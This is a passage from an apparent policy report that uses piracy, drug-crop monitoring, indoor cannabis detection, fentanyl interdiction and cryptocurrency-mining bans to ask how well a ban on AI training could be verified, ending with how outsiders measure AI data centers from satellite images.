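A skiff carrying six men looks like a fishing boat, and many of the region's real fishermen carry guns to protect themselves. Until the men raise a ladder against a ship's side, a naval officer has little evidence that they are pirates. Pirates often boarded a ship less than half an hour after they were first sighted, so a warship had to be close already to stop them. Suspects could also throw their ladders and weapons overboard when a patrol approached, and without those the case against them was usually weak. Slavers could not so easily get rid of a slave deck and a hold full of water casks.

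The International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that collects reports from ships, attributed these numbers of attacks and attempted attacks to Somali pirates:

| Year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 111 | 218 | 219 | 237 | 75 | 15 | 11 | 0 |

The count then stayed below ten every year through 2024, when the bureau recorded eight incidents. In December 2023 pirates hijacked the bulk carrier *Ruen*, the first merchant ship of that size they had taken since 2017, and held it until Indian commandos recaptured it three months later. In November 2025 attackers boarded a tanker, the *Hellas Aphrodite*, far off the Somali coast. The crew locked themselves in a fortified room, and a European warship came to their aid.

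Navies had the legal authority to catch Somali pirates, but someone still had to try the suspects. International law lets any state's warships seize pirates on the high seas, and in 2008 the United Nations Security Council authorized navies to follow them into Somali waters with the consent of Somalia's transitional government. The European Union, NATO, an American-led coalition, China, India and Russia all sent ships. Yet Jack Lang, an adviser to the UN secretary-general, reported in early 2011 that navies were releasing more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught. Kenya and Seychelles tried some of the suspects, and later arrangements sent convicted men back to prisons in Somalia.

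The hijacked ships were easy to find. At the end of 2010 pirates held 28 ships and 638 hostages, mostly at known anchorages in plain view of naval patrols. Navies seldom tried to retake the ships because the hostages might die, and owners paid ransoms.

Shipowners probably deserve much of the credit for the sharp fall in piracy after 2011. They adopted common precautions, such as higher speeds, razor wire, extra lookouts and locked refuges for the crew, and many hired armed guards. Pirates hardly ever succeeded against ships with guards aboard. Naval patrols, prosecutions and new police forces on the Somali coast all expanded around the same time, so it is again hard to divide the credit. The precautions helped because crews did not have to recognize pirates in advance. An ordinary fishing boat was unlikely to come alongside with a ladder, so a boat that did so was probably attacking.

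*Global crime governance off the eastern Africa littoral* (Bruwer, 2021) concludes that the international response contained Somali piracy without eradicating it or the conditions that caused it. New pirates can therefore still replace those who are stopped. When ransoms stopped, the gangs lost their reason to go to sea, but the coast, the boats and the poverty remained. Attacks resumed in late 2023, while many navies were busy with Houthi missile attacks on ships in and around the Red Sea.

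Bruwer also doubted that a similar effort would form against heroin and ivory smuggling in the same waters. Private companies were integral to the fight against piracy, but Bruwer found them absent from the response to smuggling. One likely reason is that piracy victims call for help at once and have money to spend on protection. Heroin shipments harm people too, but neither the sender nor the buyer wants them found.

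## Drug crops, indoor cannabis and synthetic drugs

Heroin and cocaine are easy to smuggle, but farmers grow the plants they come from in open fields. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates the area of those fields nearly every year, mostly from satellite images. Most bans on coca and opium poppy have still done badly, which suggests that drug bans have not failed mainly because enforcers could not find things. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts the world's coca at a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the area in 2014 and more than twice the area that South American growers were using when Nadelmann wrote in the late 1980s.

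Afghanistan is the main exception. The Taliban banned opium poppy in April 2022, and a year later the area under poppy had fallen by about 95%. The fields were just as easy to see before the ban, so visibility alone cannot explain the fall.

### How the UN measures drug crops

UNODC has run its crop monitoring program since 1999. It supports coca surveys in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru, and poppy surveys in Afghanistan, Mexico and Myanmar. Analysts search high-resolution satellite images for fields with the color and texture of the crop. In false-color images, which show infrared light as a visible color, healthy poppy is bright pink. Analysts often compare images from two dates, because farmers harvest poppy earlier than most crops that resemble it. UN teams also visit some of the fields.

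UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) gives two examples of mistakes the field visits caught. In northern Kandahar, analysts thought many fields held poppy, but the teams found cumin, which a UN project had encouraged farmers to plant. In the northeastern province of Badakhshan, the images showed very little poppy. Farmers there had sown about as much as the year before, but many of the plants had failed for lack of water.

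According to UNODC's *Afghanistan opium survey report 2024*, analysts study images of sample areas in the provinces with the most poppy and scale up the result. Where poppy is scarce, they use field reports to identify likely places and cover those completely. Poppy fell from roughly a sixth of Afghan farmland before the ban to about 1% in 2024, so a sample could easily miss the few valleys that still grew it.

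UNODC estimates the quantity of drugs by multiplying the area by an average yield, which was 29 kilograms per hectare for Afghan opium in 2025. Surveyors work out the opium yield from the volume of the poppies' seed capsules, but poor security keeps them out of many fields. *Opium yield estimates in Afghanistan using remote sensing* tests whether satellite measurements of how green the plants are could be used instead. Because the yield is uncertain, estimates of production carry more error than estimates of area. UNODC puts world cocaine output in 2024 at 4,100 tons, with a range of 3,800 to 4,700.

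The area figures can also be badly wrong. *Understanding the Implications of the Taliban's Opium Ban in Afghanistan*, from the United States Institute of Peace, compares UNODC's estimates with those of Alcis, a firm that runs machine-learning models on repeated images of all Afghan farmland. UNODC's images covered only 17% of arable land in 2023 and 18% in 2024. UNODC estimated that the poppy area rose from 10,800 hectares in 2023 to 12,800 in 2024, while Alcis estimated that it fell from 22,693 to 7,382. In Badakhshan, UNODC estimated that it grew nearly fivefold, while Alcis estimated that it fell by about half.

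USIP sides with Alcis, I think rightly, because UNODC used sampling in about half the provinces when poppy was rare in nearly all of them. UNODC also declared two provinces poppy-free in 2023 where Alcis found about 3,600 hectares of poppy. But Alcis later revised its own first estimate for 2023, which was 31,000 hectares. Errors this large make year-to-year changes hard to judge, though both sets of figures show that poppy cultivation collapsed after the ban, by nearly 90% in 2023 according to Alcis.

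The most recent UNODC surveys found these areas:

| Country | Crop | Year | Hectares | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Coca | 2024 | 261,386 | up 3.5% |
| Myanmar | Opium poppy | 2025 | 53,100 | up 17% |
| Afghanistan | Opium poppy | 2026 | more than 43,000 | up 330% |

### Coca in Colombia

UNODC's *Colombia potential cocaine production increased by 53 per cent in 2023* reported a then-record 253,000 hectares of coca in Colombia that year, with growth in 16 of the 19 departments that produce it. *Por cada hectárea de cebolla cabezona, hay 25,19 sembradas* (Murcia and Medina Ariza, 2026) reported a higher figure for 2024.

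UNODC published the 2024 survey only in June 2026, after a long argument that was largely about yields. Its 2023 survey had raised the estimate of potential cocaine production by 53%, although the coca area had grown by only 10%, and President Gustavo Petro asked for a review of the method. According to Indepaz (2026), a Colombian peace institute, officials and UNODC staff worked on this from October 2025 to April 2026 while publication was on hold. The government then accepted the 3.5% rise in area, as Parada Lugo (2026) reported in *Colombian government reconciles with the UN, publishes 2024 report on illicit crops*.

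The Colombian state knows roughly where the coca is. *Cultivos de coca en Colombia alcanzan un nuevo récord* (El País, Cali, 2026) attributes the record cultivation to reduced eradication, control of territory and the profits of the trade. The fields have become concentrated in border areas and in the territories of ethnic communities, where the state is often weak and armed groups are strong. Petro also chose not to go after most of the fields. The Wilson Center's *Colombia's Cocaine Moment of Truth* describes a policy of letting small farmers keep growing coca while the police tried to intercept cocaine on its way out. This spared poor families but moved enforcement from the stage that is easiest to see to one that is much harder to see. Colombia's next president has promised a harder line.

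Earlier governments did attack the fields. Between 1995 and 2000, the area planted with coca in Peru and Bolivia fell from about 164,000 hectares to 58,000, after Peru's air force began shooting down smugglers' planes and Bolivia pulled up coca bushes. Over the same years, the area in Colombia rose from about 51,000 to 163,000, so the total for the three countries barely changed.

Colombia then sprayed its coca with herbicide from the air until 2015. The area under coca had fallen to about 48,000 hectares by 2013, but spraying probably contributed little to the decline. Colombia had agreed not to spray close to the border with Ecuador, and the economists Daniel Mejía, Pascual Restrepo and Sandra Rozo compared land just inside and just outside this no-spray zone. They estimated that spraying one more hectare reduced coca by only 0.02 to 0.03 hectares. Farmers cut sprayed bushes back so that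 they would regrow, or planted elsewhere. Uprooting by hand and the army's gains against guerrillas may explain more of the decline.

### Poppy in Afghanistan

From 2002 to 2021, the US-backed Afghan government was formally committed to stopping opium, and the United States spent roughly $9 billion on the effort. Poppy cultivation still reached its record in 2017. The Taliban had banned the crop in 2000, and the area planted fell from about 82,000 hectares to 8,000 in a year. After American and allied forces drove the Taliban from power, it quickly rose back to 74,000.

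UNODC's estimates, including some that Amu TV and Afghan Paper (2026) reported, show what happened after the second ban:

| Year | Poppy (hectares) | Opium (tons) | Farmers' income from opium (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | 1,360 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | 113 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | 260 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | 134 |
| 2026 | more than 43,000 | just under 1,500 | about 525 |

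The Taliban controlled nearly all the farmland and were willing to use force against the people who worked it. In most places farmers simply stopped planting. Even in Badakhshan, where the Taliban were weaker, USIP attributes the fall in planting that Alcis found in 2024 mainly to farmers' caution and not to eradication. Visibility seems to matter because a farmer who cannot hide a field, and believes that soldiers will plow it up, has little reason to sow it. A government with a credible threat can therefore keep far more land from being planted than it could plow up.

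The threat was always more credible in some places than in others. In 2025 farmers in Badakhshan burned tractors and blocked roads to stop eradication teams, and the clashes killed around a dozen civilians. Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban* found that people kept growing poppy where local officials could not or would not fully stop them.

Opium production in Afghanistan rose in 2026, and farmers had begun to hide the crop, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). They put small plots inside cereal fields or walled compounds, and staggered planting so that the plots didn't all flower at once. Afghan Paper, a Persian-language news site, reported from the same survey that more than 90% of poppy fields in Helmand province were hidden in these ways. UNODC still found enough of these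 fields to count them, but satellites and field teams may have missed others, so the true area may be larger.

Small plots are worth planting because the ban made opium expensive. A kilogram sold for less than $100 before the ban, $780 in 2024 and $500 in 2026. In 2025 a hectare of poppy in Helmand earned about $17,000, and a hectare of wheat about $800. A tenth of a hectare of poppy, small enough to fit inside a wheat field, would have earned about twice as much as a hectare of wheat.

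*Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) quotes growers who spoke of debt, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Better rain also helped the 2026 harvest. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy in 2026, yet their interior ministry insists that cultivation is almost zero, according to *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (Pajhwok Afghan News, 2026). The ban has weakened but not collapsed. Farmers across Afghanistan planted much less poppy in 2026 than Helmand's farmers alone planted in 2022.

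Bjelica and Himmat, in *Migrating Poppy Cultivation*, spoke to Afghans who had moved to Balochistan, in Pakistan, to grow poppy, as others had done after the ban of 2000. Mansfield (2026), in *The return of the Golden Crescent?*, reports large drip-irrigated plots in the Iranian province across the border, in a region where the Afghan, Pakistani and Iranian governments all lack firm control. Officials in two countries near Afghanistan destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 in 2022. UNODC thinks this could be the balloon effect, in which pressure in one country pushes an illegal trade into another, but says it needs more information. Its regular poppy surveys do not include Pakistan or Iran, so nobody can say how much of the Afghan decline is offset by cultivation there.

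Traders also held large stocks from the bumper crops of 2022 and earlier. According to Mansfield, these stocks and the new fields abroad kept heroin flowing to Europe. UNODC first found early signs that the European supply was shrinking in 2026. A ban can therefore stop almost all of a country's production for several years before buyers notice.

By 2025, Myanmar was growing more opium poppy than Afghanistan. Mishra (2025), in *Myanmar*, links the ten-year high in poppy cultivation to civil war and economic collapse. The Star's *Myanmar's opium poppy cultivation hits highest level in a decade, UN says* (2025) adds that the price of opium has doubled since 2020, and that surveyors found poppy in the Sagaing region for the first time. The Afghan ban may have helped to keep prices up, but cultivation in Myanmar began rising before the Taliban enforced the ban.

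### Cannabis moves indoors

American cannabis growers, unlike poppy farmers, could give up fields altogether. From 1983 California sent helicopters over its northern hills each year to look for the plants. The Supreme Court let police look without a warrant into a fenced backyard from a plane in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), and through gaps in a greenhouse roof from a helicopter in *Florida v. Riley* (1989). Many growers moved their plants under solid roofs.

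Growing a drug crop indoors is practical only if the crop sells for enough to cover the electric light. At Afghan yields, a square meter of poppy gives about three grams of opium, worth less than $2 to the farmer even at 2025 prices, which is too little to pay for the lighting. Cannabis under lamps gives several hundred grams per square meter, several times a year, and each gram sells for far more.

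Indoor growers had no visible field, but they needed a lot of electricity. A typical lamp drew 1,000 watts, and growers ran it for about 18 hours a day while the plants were young and 12 hours a day once they flowered. Ten lamps used 120 to 180 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about 30 for an average American home. Evan Mills, an energy analyst, estimated in 2012 that indoor cannabis consumed about 1% of all the electricity in the United States.

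Police therefore turned to power companies for customers' electricity records. American courts have generally held that customers have no constitutional right to keep these records private. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view in *R. v. Plant* (1993), after police in Calgary found a house using four times as much electricity as comparable homes. Canadian police also had utilities attach a recording meter to the line into a suspect's house. A heavy load that switches on and off every 12 hours strongly suggests flowering cannabis, so the pattern was more useful to police than the monthly total. Growers learned to wire around the meter, run diesel generators, or spread their plants over several rented houses.

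The lamps also give off heat, and police began to carry thermal cameras in cars and aircraft. In January 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in a house in Florence, Oregon. They scanned it from a car for a few minutes and saw that the garage roof and one wall were much warmer than the neighboring homes. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

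In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was a search and required a warrant. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion applies when police use a device that the public does not generally use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going inside. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the agents had only measured heat on the outside of the walls. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in *R. v. Tessling* (2004) that police could scan homes from the air without a warrant.

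*Kyllo* protects homes, and Scalia distinguished it from an earlier case in which the court let regulators photograph a chemical plant from the air, because a factory does not have the privacy of a house. The ruling would therefore give little protection to the owner of a warehouse full of lamps, or of a data center whose heat and power use reveal it.

It is hard to tell how well these methods worked. In 2010 police working with the US Drug Enforcement Administration destroyed about ten million cannabis plants, fewer than half a million of them indoors. Nobody knows how many plants were being grown indoors, so these figures don't give a detection rate, but they are consistent with indoor crops being harder to find. Heat and power use are also weak evidence of what a building is for. In May 2021 police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit that looked like a cannabis farm.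 It had heavy wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside, police found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity.

### Drugs made in laboratories

Chemists make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, from industrial chemicals, so there is no crop that satellites could detect. Fentanyl is roughly 50 times as potent as heroin. A commission set up by the US Congress estimated in 2022 that three to five tons of pure fentanyl would meet American demand for illegal opioids for a year. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that Americans consumed about 47 tons of pure heroin in 2016. Five tons would fit in a single truck, and millions of trucks and tens of millions of cars enter the United States from Mexico every year.

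American border officers seized about 27,000 pounds (12 tons) of fentanyl in the 2023 fiscal year, nearly all of it heavily diluted. If a tenth of that weight was actual fentanyl, they caught a little over one ton, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of what traffickers sent. The trade survived because fentanyl is so cheap to make. A trafficker who loses a quarter of shipments can make up the loss by producing a third more, at little expense. Fentanyl's low volume hurts interdiction mostly by making losses easy to replace, and less by making every shipment impossible to find.

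Bans on production also moved the trade. Much of the fentanyl in the United States once came from China by mail. After China placed the whole family of fentanyl drugs under legal control in May 2019, Mexican groups took over production, using Chinese chemicals.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement can work further up the supply chain. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, and so did the purity of seized fentanyl. In *Science* in January 2026, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues proposed the hypothesis that the fentanyl supply had shrunk, possibly because China had tightened its control of the chemicals used to make it. Wider distribution of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and a shrinking number of people at risk could also account for part of the fall in deaths.

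### The drug record and the four questions

| | Coca in Colombia | Poppy under the Taliban | Indoor cannabis | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can enforcers find it? | Yes | Mostly, though farmers now hide plots | Sometimes | Some shipments, few laboratories |
| Can they tell that it is banned? | Yes | Yes, with field visits | Usually only once inside | Yes, with a chemical test |
| Can they act? | Often not, for lack of control or will | Yes, less so in Badakhshan | Yes, with a warrant | At the border, but laboratories are mostly abroad |
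| Can they stop replacement? | No | At home for three years, not abroad | No | Rarely |

Colombia is evidence against the simple claim that bans fail because people can hide what is banned. Its coca has been in plain view for decades, and it has survived because of weak state control, farmers' poverty, steady demand for cocaine and, recently, government policy. These are close to the obstacles that Nadelmann himself listed, and they also fit the rival accounts that stress demand and political interests. Poppy growing under the former Afghan government is similar evidence.

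The best support for Nadelmann comes from Afghanistan after 2022, where the Taliban enforced the same ban against poppy and methamphetamine. Poppy nearly disappeared. Methamphetamine, which people there make in small laboratories, apparently did not, since UNODC found that seizures in the region rose and prices in Afghanistan fell. The Taliban's commitment and police were the same for both drugs, and the large difference was that soldiers could see only poppy from the road. The comparison is imperfect because UNODC could not rule out that some of the methamphetamine came from other countries.

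Growers' behavior is also evidence that being seen made a difference. People in Helmand gave up large fields for scattered plots, and cannabis growers paid enormous electricity bills to grow indoors instead of using free sunlight.

An AI ban could provoke a similar response. Frontier training is now at least as visible as a poppy field, and a government that controlled its territory and meant to enforce a ban could probably stop most of it quickly. Developers would then have strong reasons to look for smaller and better-hidden ways to train. Their success would depend on how far training can shrink and how easily they could get more chips, which are much harder to replace than seeds.

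## Bans on cryptocurrency mining

Bans on cryptocurrency mining are the closest case on record to a ban on AI training, because both target large-scale computing. Miners, like indoor cannabis growers, can work out of sight but cannot hide their electricity use. China banned mining in 2021, and Iran allows it only with a license. Illegal mining has continued in both countries, and in China it probably uses more than a gigawatt of power.

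Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, keeps its transactions in a public chain of data blocks. To add a block, a computer must find a number that, when combined with the block's data and run through a fixed formula, gives a result beginning with enough zeros. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second. The first miner to succeed earns fees and new bitcoins, which have been set at 3.125 per block since April 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), the network adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes, and many miners join pools that share the work and the reward.

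Mining machines run day and night, and nearly all their electricity turns into heat. Two models that the Congressional Research Service describes draw 3.3 and 5.3 kilowatts, compared with a little over 10 for a server with eight H100s. A hall full of either shows up as a large, steady load on an electricity meter and as a heat source on a thermal camera. The buildings differ more. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, describes mining machines stacked in shipping containers or warehouses, usually with big fans and without the backup power and active cooling of an ordinary data center.

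### China's ban

China's share of world bitcoin mining was already falling before the 2021 crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). In May and June 2021 the central government called for an end to mining and provinces ordered mines to close. The world's total hashrate, the number of guesses made per second, fell to 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) per second on June 27. It was back to 194 by December 21, close to its level before the ban, because miners had moved their machines abroad and others had expanded. The American share rose from 16.8% at the end of April to 35.4% at the end of August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% (Rauchs 2021). Part of these increases came from the shutdown of Chinese machines, which raised every other country's share.

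The total is reliable because anyone can estimate it from how quickly new blocks appear. The location of the machines is much less certain. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put China's share at effectively zero in July and August 2021, and then at 22% in September. The estimates since then are:

| Date | China's estimated share | Estimated hashrate (exahashes per second) |
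|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

The first three rows come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose researchers infer miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to a few cooperating pools. The Centre's *Methodology* says that these pools cover only 32% to 38% of world hashrate, and that most of them once had their headquarters in China. Miners can also appear to be in another country by connecting through a server there. Germany and Ireland had reported shares of 3% and 2%, although the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either.

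The return from zero to 30 exahashes in one month is therefore suspicious. It would have taken about 300,000 of the best machines then on sale, and nobody could have found hidden sites for so many in a few weeks. The Cambridge team thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign servers for the first two months and went back to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Using a distant server costs miners money, because a miner whose block arrives late may lose the reward to a rival. If this explanation is right, Chinese mining never fell to zero. The later figures could be too high or too low, but they are good evidence that a lot of mining survived.

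The last two rows come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with machine sales and the use of mining software, so it does not depend on internet addresses alone (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world, behind the United States and Russia. Machine sales are consistent with that ranking. China's share of revenue at Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, rose from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

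Mining at 115 exahashes takes between 1.5 and 3 gigawatts, depending on how efficient the machines are. That is enough power for 150 to 300 AI sites of 10 megawatts, each with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the mining is well hidden, in small scattered sites with their own electricity supply. But much of the revival has been in Xinjiang, which has cheap power that the grid cannot carry to other provinces. In a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025), a private miner there described starting up in late 2024. Local officials and power companies can hardly have missed all of this, so they probably tolerated part of it.

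Chinese authorities acted against miners in Xinjiang in December 2025, but the first reports greatly overstated the effect. A former co-chair of Canaan said that at least 400,000 machines had shut down and that world hashrate had fallen by about 100 exahashes, or 8%, in a day. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported a similar figure from industry sources. Within days, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) had cut the estimate to about 20 exahashes. Hashrate estimates for a single day are unreliable because miners find only about 144 blocks a day, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 8%. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes some of China's decline since then to enforcement in Xinjiang, but Bitcoin's price had also halved and most countries were losing hashrate.

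### Iran's licensing rule

Iran legalized mining in 2019 for operators with a government permit, but household and farm electricity was so cheap that few miners had much reason to apply. Tavanir, the state power company, estimates that consumers pay about a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce. In May 2021 the government banned all mining for nearly four months to prevent summer blackouts. The next month, Tehran police seized 7,000 machines from one illegal mining farm, their largest haul until then, according to Algemeiner's *Iran Seizes 7,000 Cryptocurrency Computer Miners, Largest Haul to Date* (2021).

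Tavanir seized more than 240,000 machines in the three years to early 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). The machines had used about 800 megawatts. IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) gives an estimate that three times as many were still running, which would mean inspectors had found about a quarter of the total. Smugglers brought in replacements by boat.

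Many of the sites were tiny. According to DigitalMoneyBox's *Iran Continues Crackdown on Illegal Crypto Mining, Seizes Hundreds of Mining Rigs*, Tavanir's staff found 227 machines in 14 household farms in one week. In Alborz province, officials closed 26 farms between March and June 2025 and found only 168 machines, six or seven per farm. A farm of that size draws about 20 kilowatts.

According to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025), officials find illegal mines by looking for unusually high electricity use, and for surveillance cameras on buildings that seem to have nothing worth guarding, such as abandoned houses and empty shops. In Ahvaz, 108 machines in a disused factory lowered the local voltage until the neighbors complained. Tavanir, the state power company, also pays up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300) for a tip. A deputy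 director said that public help had been crucial, especially in large industrial areas, where a mine is harder to spot because many of its neighbors also use a lot of power.

Nobody has a good count of the machines that remain. When Iran's internet went down during the conflict with Israel in 2025, national electricity use fell by 2,400 megawatts, and Tavanir attributed this to more than 900,000 illegal machines losing their connection. But wartime also closes offices and factories, which reduces electricity use. Hashrate Index put all Iranian mining at about 7 exahashes at that time. Even if all of it came from Antminer S9s, an old and inefficient model, it would take only about 500,000 machines and 700 megawatts. Either most Iranian miners were hiding their location well, which is quite possible, or Tavanir attributed far too much of the drop to them. Tavanir has an obvious interest in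 blaming blackouts on illegal miners.

Iran's estimated hashrate had dropped to about 2 exahashes by mid-2026. Philpot attributes the collapse to the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026, which damaged the energy system. Seizures probably mattered much less. The government is still tightening the rules. *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reported in August that police had seized 7,556 machines in four months, and officials were still offering rewards for tips, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). On December 2, parliament approved the first article of a bill that would make illegal miners forfeit their machines and pay two to four times the cost of the power they used, with possible prison for repeat offenders, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026).

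### Counting mines in the United States

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in most of the United States, so miners there had little need to hide, but the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, still struggled to count them. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) gives three reasons: mines range from a single computer to an enormous hall, they move in search of cheaper power, and operators often do not publish how much electricity they use.

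The agency tried two methods. The first took Cambridge's estimate of the power used by all Bitcoin mining and assumed that 38% of it was in the United States, which gave 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity use. The 38% was two years old and came from the internet addresses described above. For the second method, EIA staff compiled a list of mines from trade publications, company accounts, news stories and miners' letters to members of Congress. They found 137 mines and could establish the maximum power of 101, which totaled 10,275 megawatts. Those 101 averaged about 100 megawatts each, so the list probably missed many small mines. Staff also noticed that five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania had begun generating much more after miners moved in.

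In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) obtained emergency approval for a compulsory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. Mining companies sued, and the agency withdrew the survey on March 1. By April 2026 it had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service, though it had announced three voluntary pilot studies of data centers and planned a compulsory survey after them. The lawsuit stopped the survey within weeks, even though the government had legal authority to question its own power users, so an AI agreement that relied on domestic reporting would need firmer legal backing.

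Satellites can show some of what operators don't report. Two of the largest mines on the EIA's list stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and each can draw up to 500 megawatts. In January 2026 SatVu, a British company, published a thermal satellite image of a large mine in Rockdale, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were running and which were idle. SatVu sells such images, and it already knew where the mine was. The heat also doesn't show what the machines are computing.

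### How far AI training resembles mining

Miners can spread their machines across many buildings and earn nearly as much, because each machine works without needing another's results. An owner of 3,000 machines who fears a raid can put ten in each of 300 buildings. The chips in a large training run have so far had to stay together, because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data center. Unless decentralized training removes that limit, a developer who scatters the chips has to accept a much slower run. This difference is the main reason to expect a ban on frontier training to work better than the mining bans.

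A ban on AI training is harder to enforce if the compute threshold is lower. Scher and colleagues would forbid training at 10^24 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could reach in about four months at full speed, or perhaps a year at realistic speeds. They would draw a little over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 40 mining machines. Iranian inspectors have found many farms smaller than that, but Tavanir itself estimates that they have missed most of the machines. To reach the 10^27 FLOP threshold in looser proposals, a developer would need thousands of chips for years, so Iran's difficulties are much less relevant.

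Miners are also so sensitive to the price of electricity that they go where it is cheap or steal it, which makes them easier to find. At mid-2026 prices, one of the machines that the Congressional Research Service describes would earn roughly $1,500 a year but cost around $10,000 a year to run on a diesel generator. An H100 chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws about a kilowatt, so running it on diesel would add perhaps $3,000 a year. A secret AI developer could therefore afford to generate its own power and stay out of utility records. The fuel deliveries would be harder to hide, since a 10-megawatt site would need about two tanker trucks of diesel every day.

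Inspectors who find a mine have a much easier job than AI inspectors would, because modern Bitcoin machines have chips that can only mine. An unlicensed machine is therefore enough to prove a violation, as a slave deck was on a merchant ship. Bitcoin's public hashrate also made it obvious worldwide in June 2021 that a great many machines had stopped, whereas a developer can train an AI model in secret without publishing anything.

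Bans on cryptocurrency mining failed even though three companies make more than 85% of mining machines. Canaan's sales in China boomed while mining there was illegal. Few companies make advanced AI chips either, but this will help a ban on training only if governments regulate those companies and check where the chips go. Miners moved to Kazakhstan and the United States, and world hashrate recovered within about six months of China's ban. This suggests that AI developers could also leave quickly if only one country banned training, though large AI sites would take longer to rebuild.

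States also mine for themselves. Iran has turned subsidized energy into bitcoin to get around sanctions. In Venezuela, estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 exahashes in the spring of 2026, even as the government reaffirmed a nationwide ban. According to Philpot, this is because the state runs most of the country's mines and directs its crackdowns at private miners on the residential grid. Governments have far stronger reasons to want advanced AI than bitcoins. Tavanir can read its customers' meters, send inspectors to their doors and pay their neighbors for tips, but a foreign government that suspected Iran of secret training could do none of this and would have to rely on what it could observe from outside.

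## What outsiders can see of AI data centers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes estimates of the size and power use of 99 AI data centers, based mainly on satellite images and public documents. Its work shows that outsiders can find and measure very large sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. Small sites are much harder to pick out, and satellite images do not show what the chips inside a building are computing.

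### How Epoch AI measures a site

According to Epoch AI's account of its methods, its researchers usually begin with a lead from a company announcement, news story, social media post or someone else's database. When *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the site because the buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find other data centers by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

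They then have to confirm that a building is a data center, since a warehouse is also a large box with a flat roof. They look for three features together:

- cooling units, which are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building;
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along one side;
- a substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States this is typically an open gray yard full of electrical equipment, but in China it is often inside a building.

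Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent and detailed enough to show when builders clear the land and put on a roof. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels 30 centimeters across or smaller. An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the public application lists their number and power. Companies often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' combined power is a useful check on its size, though this is less true of the largest AI sites.

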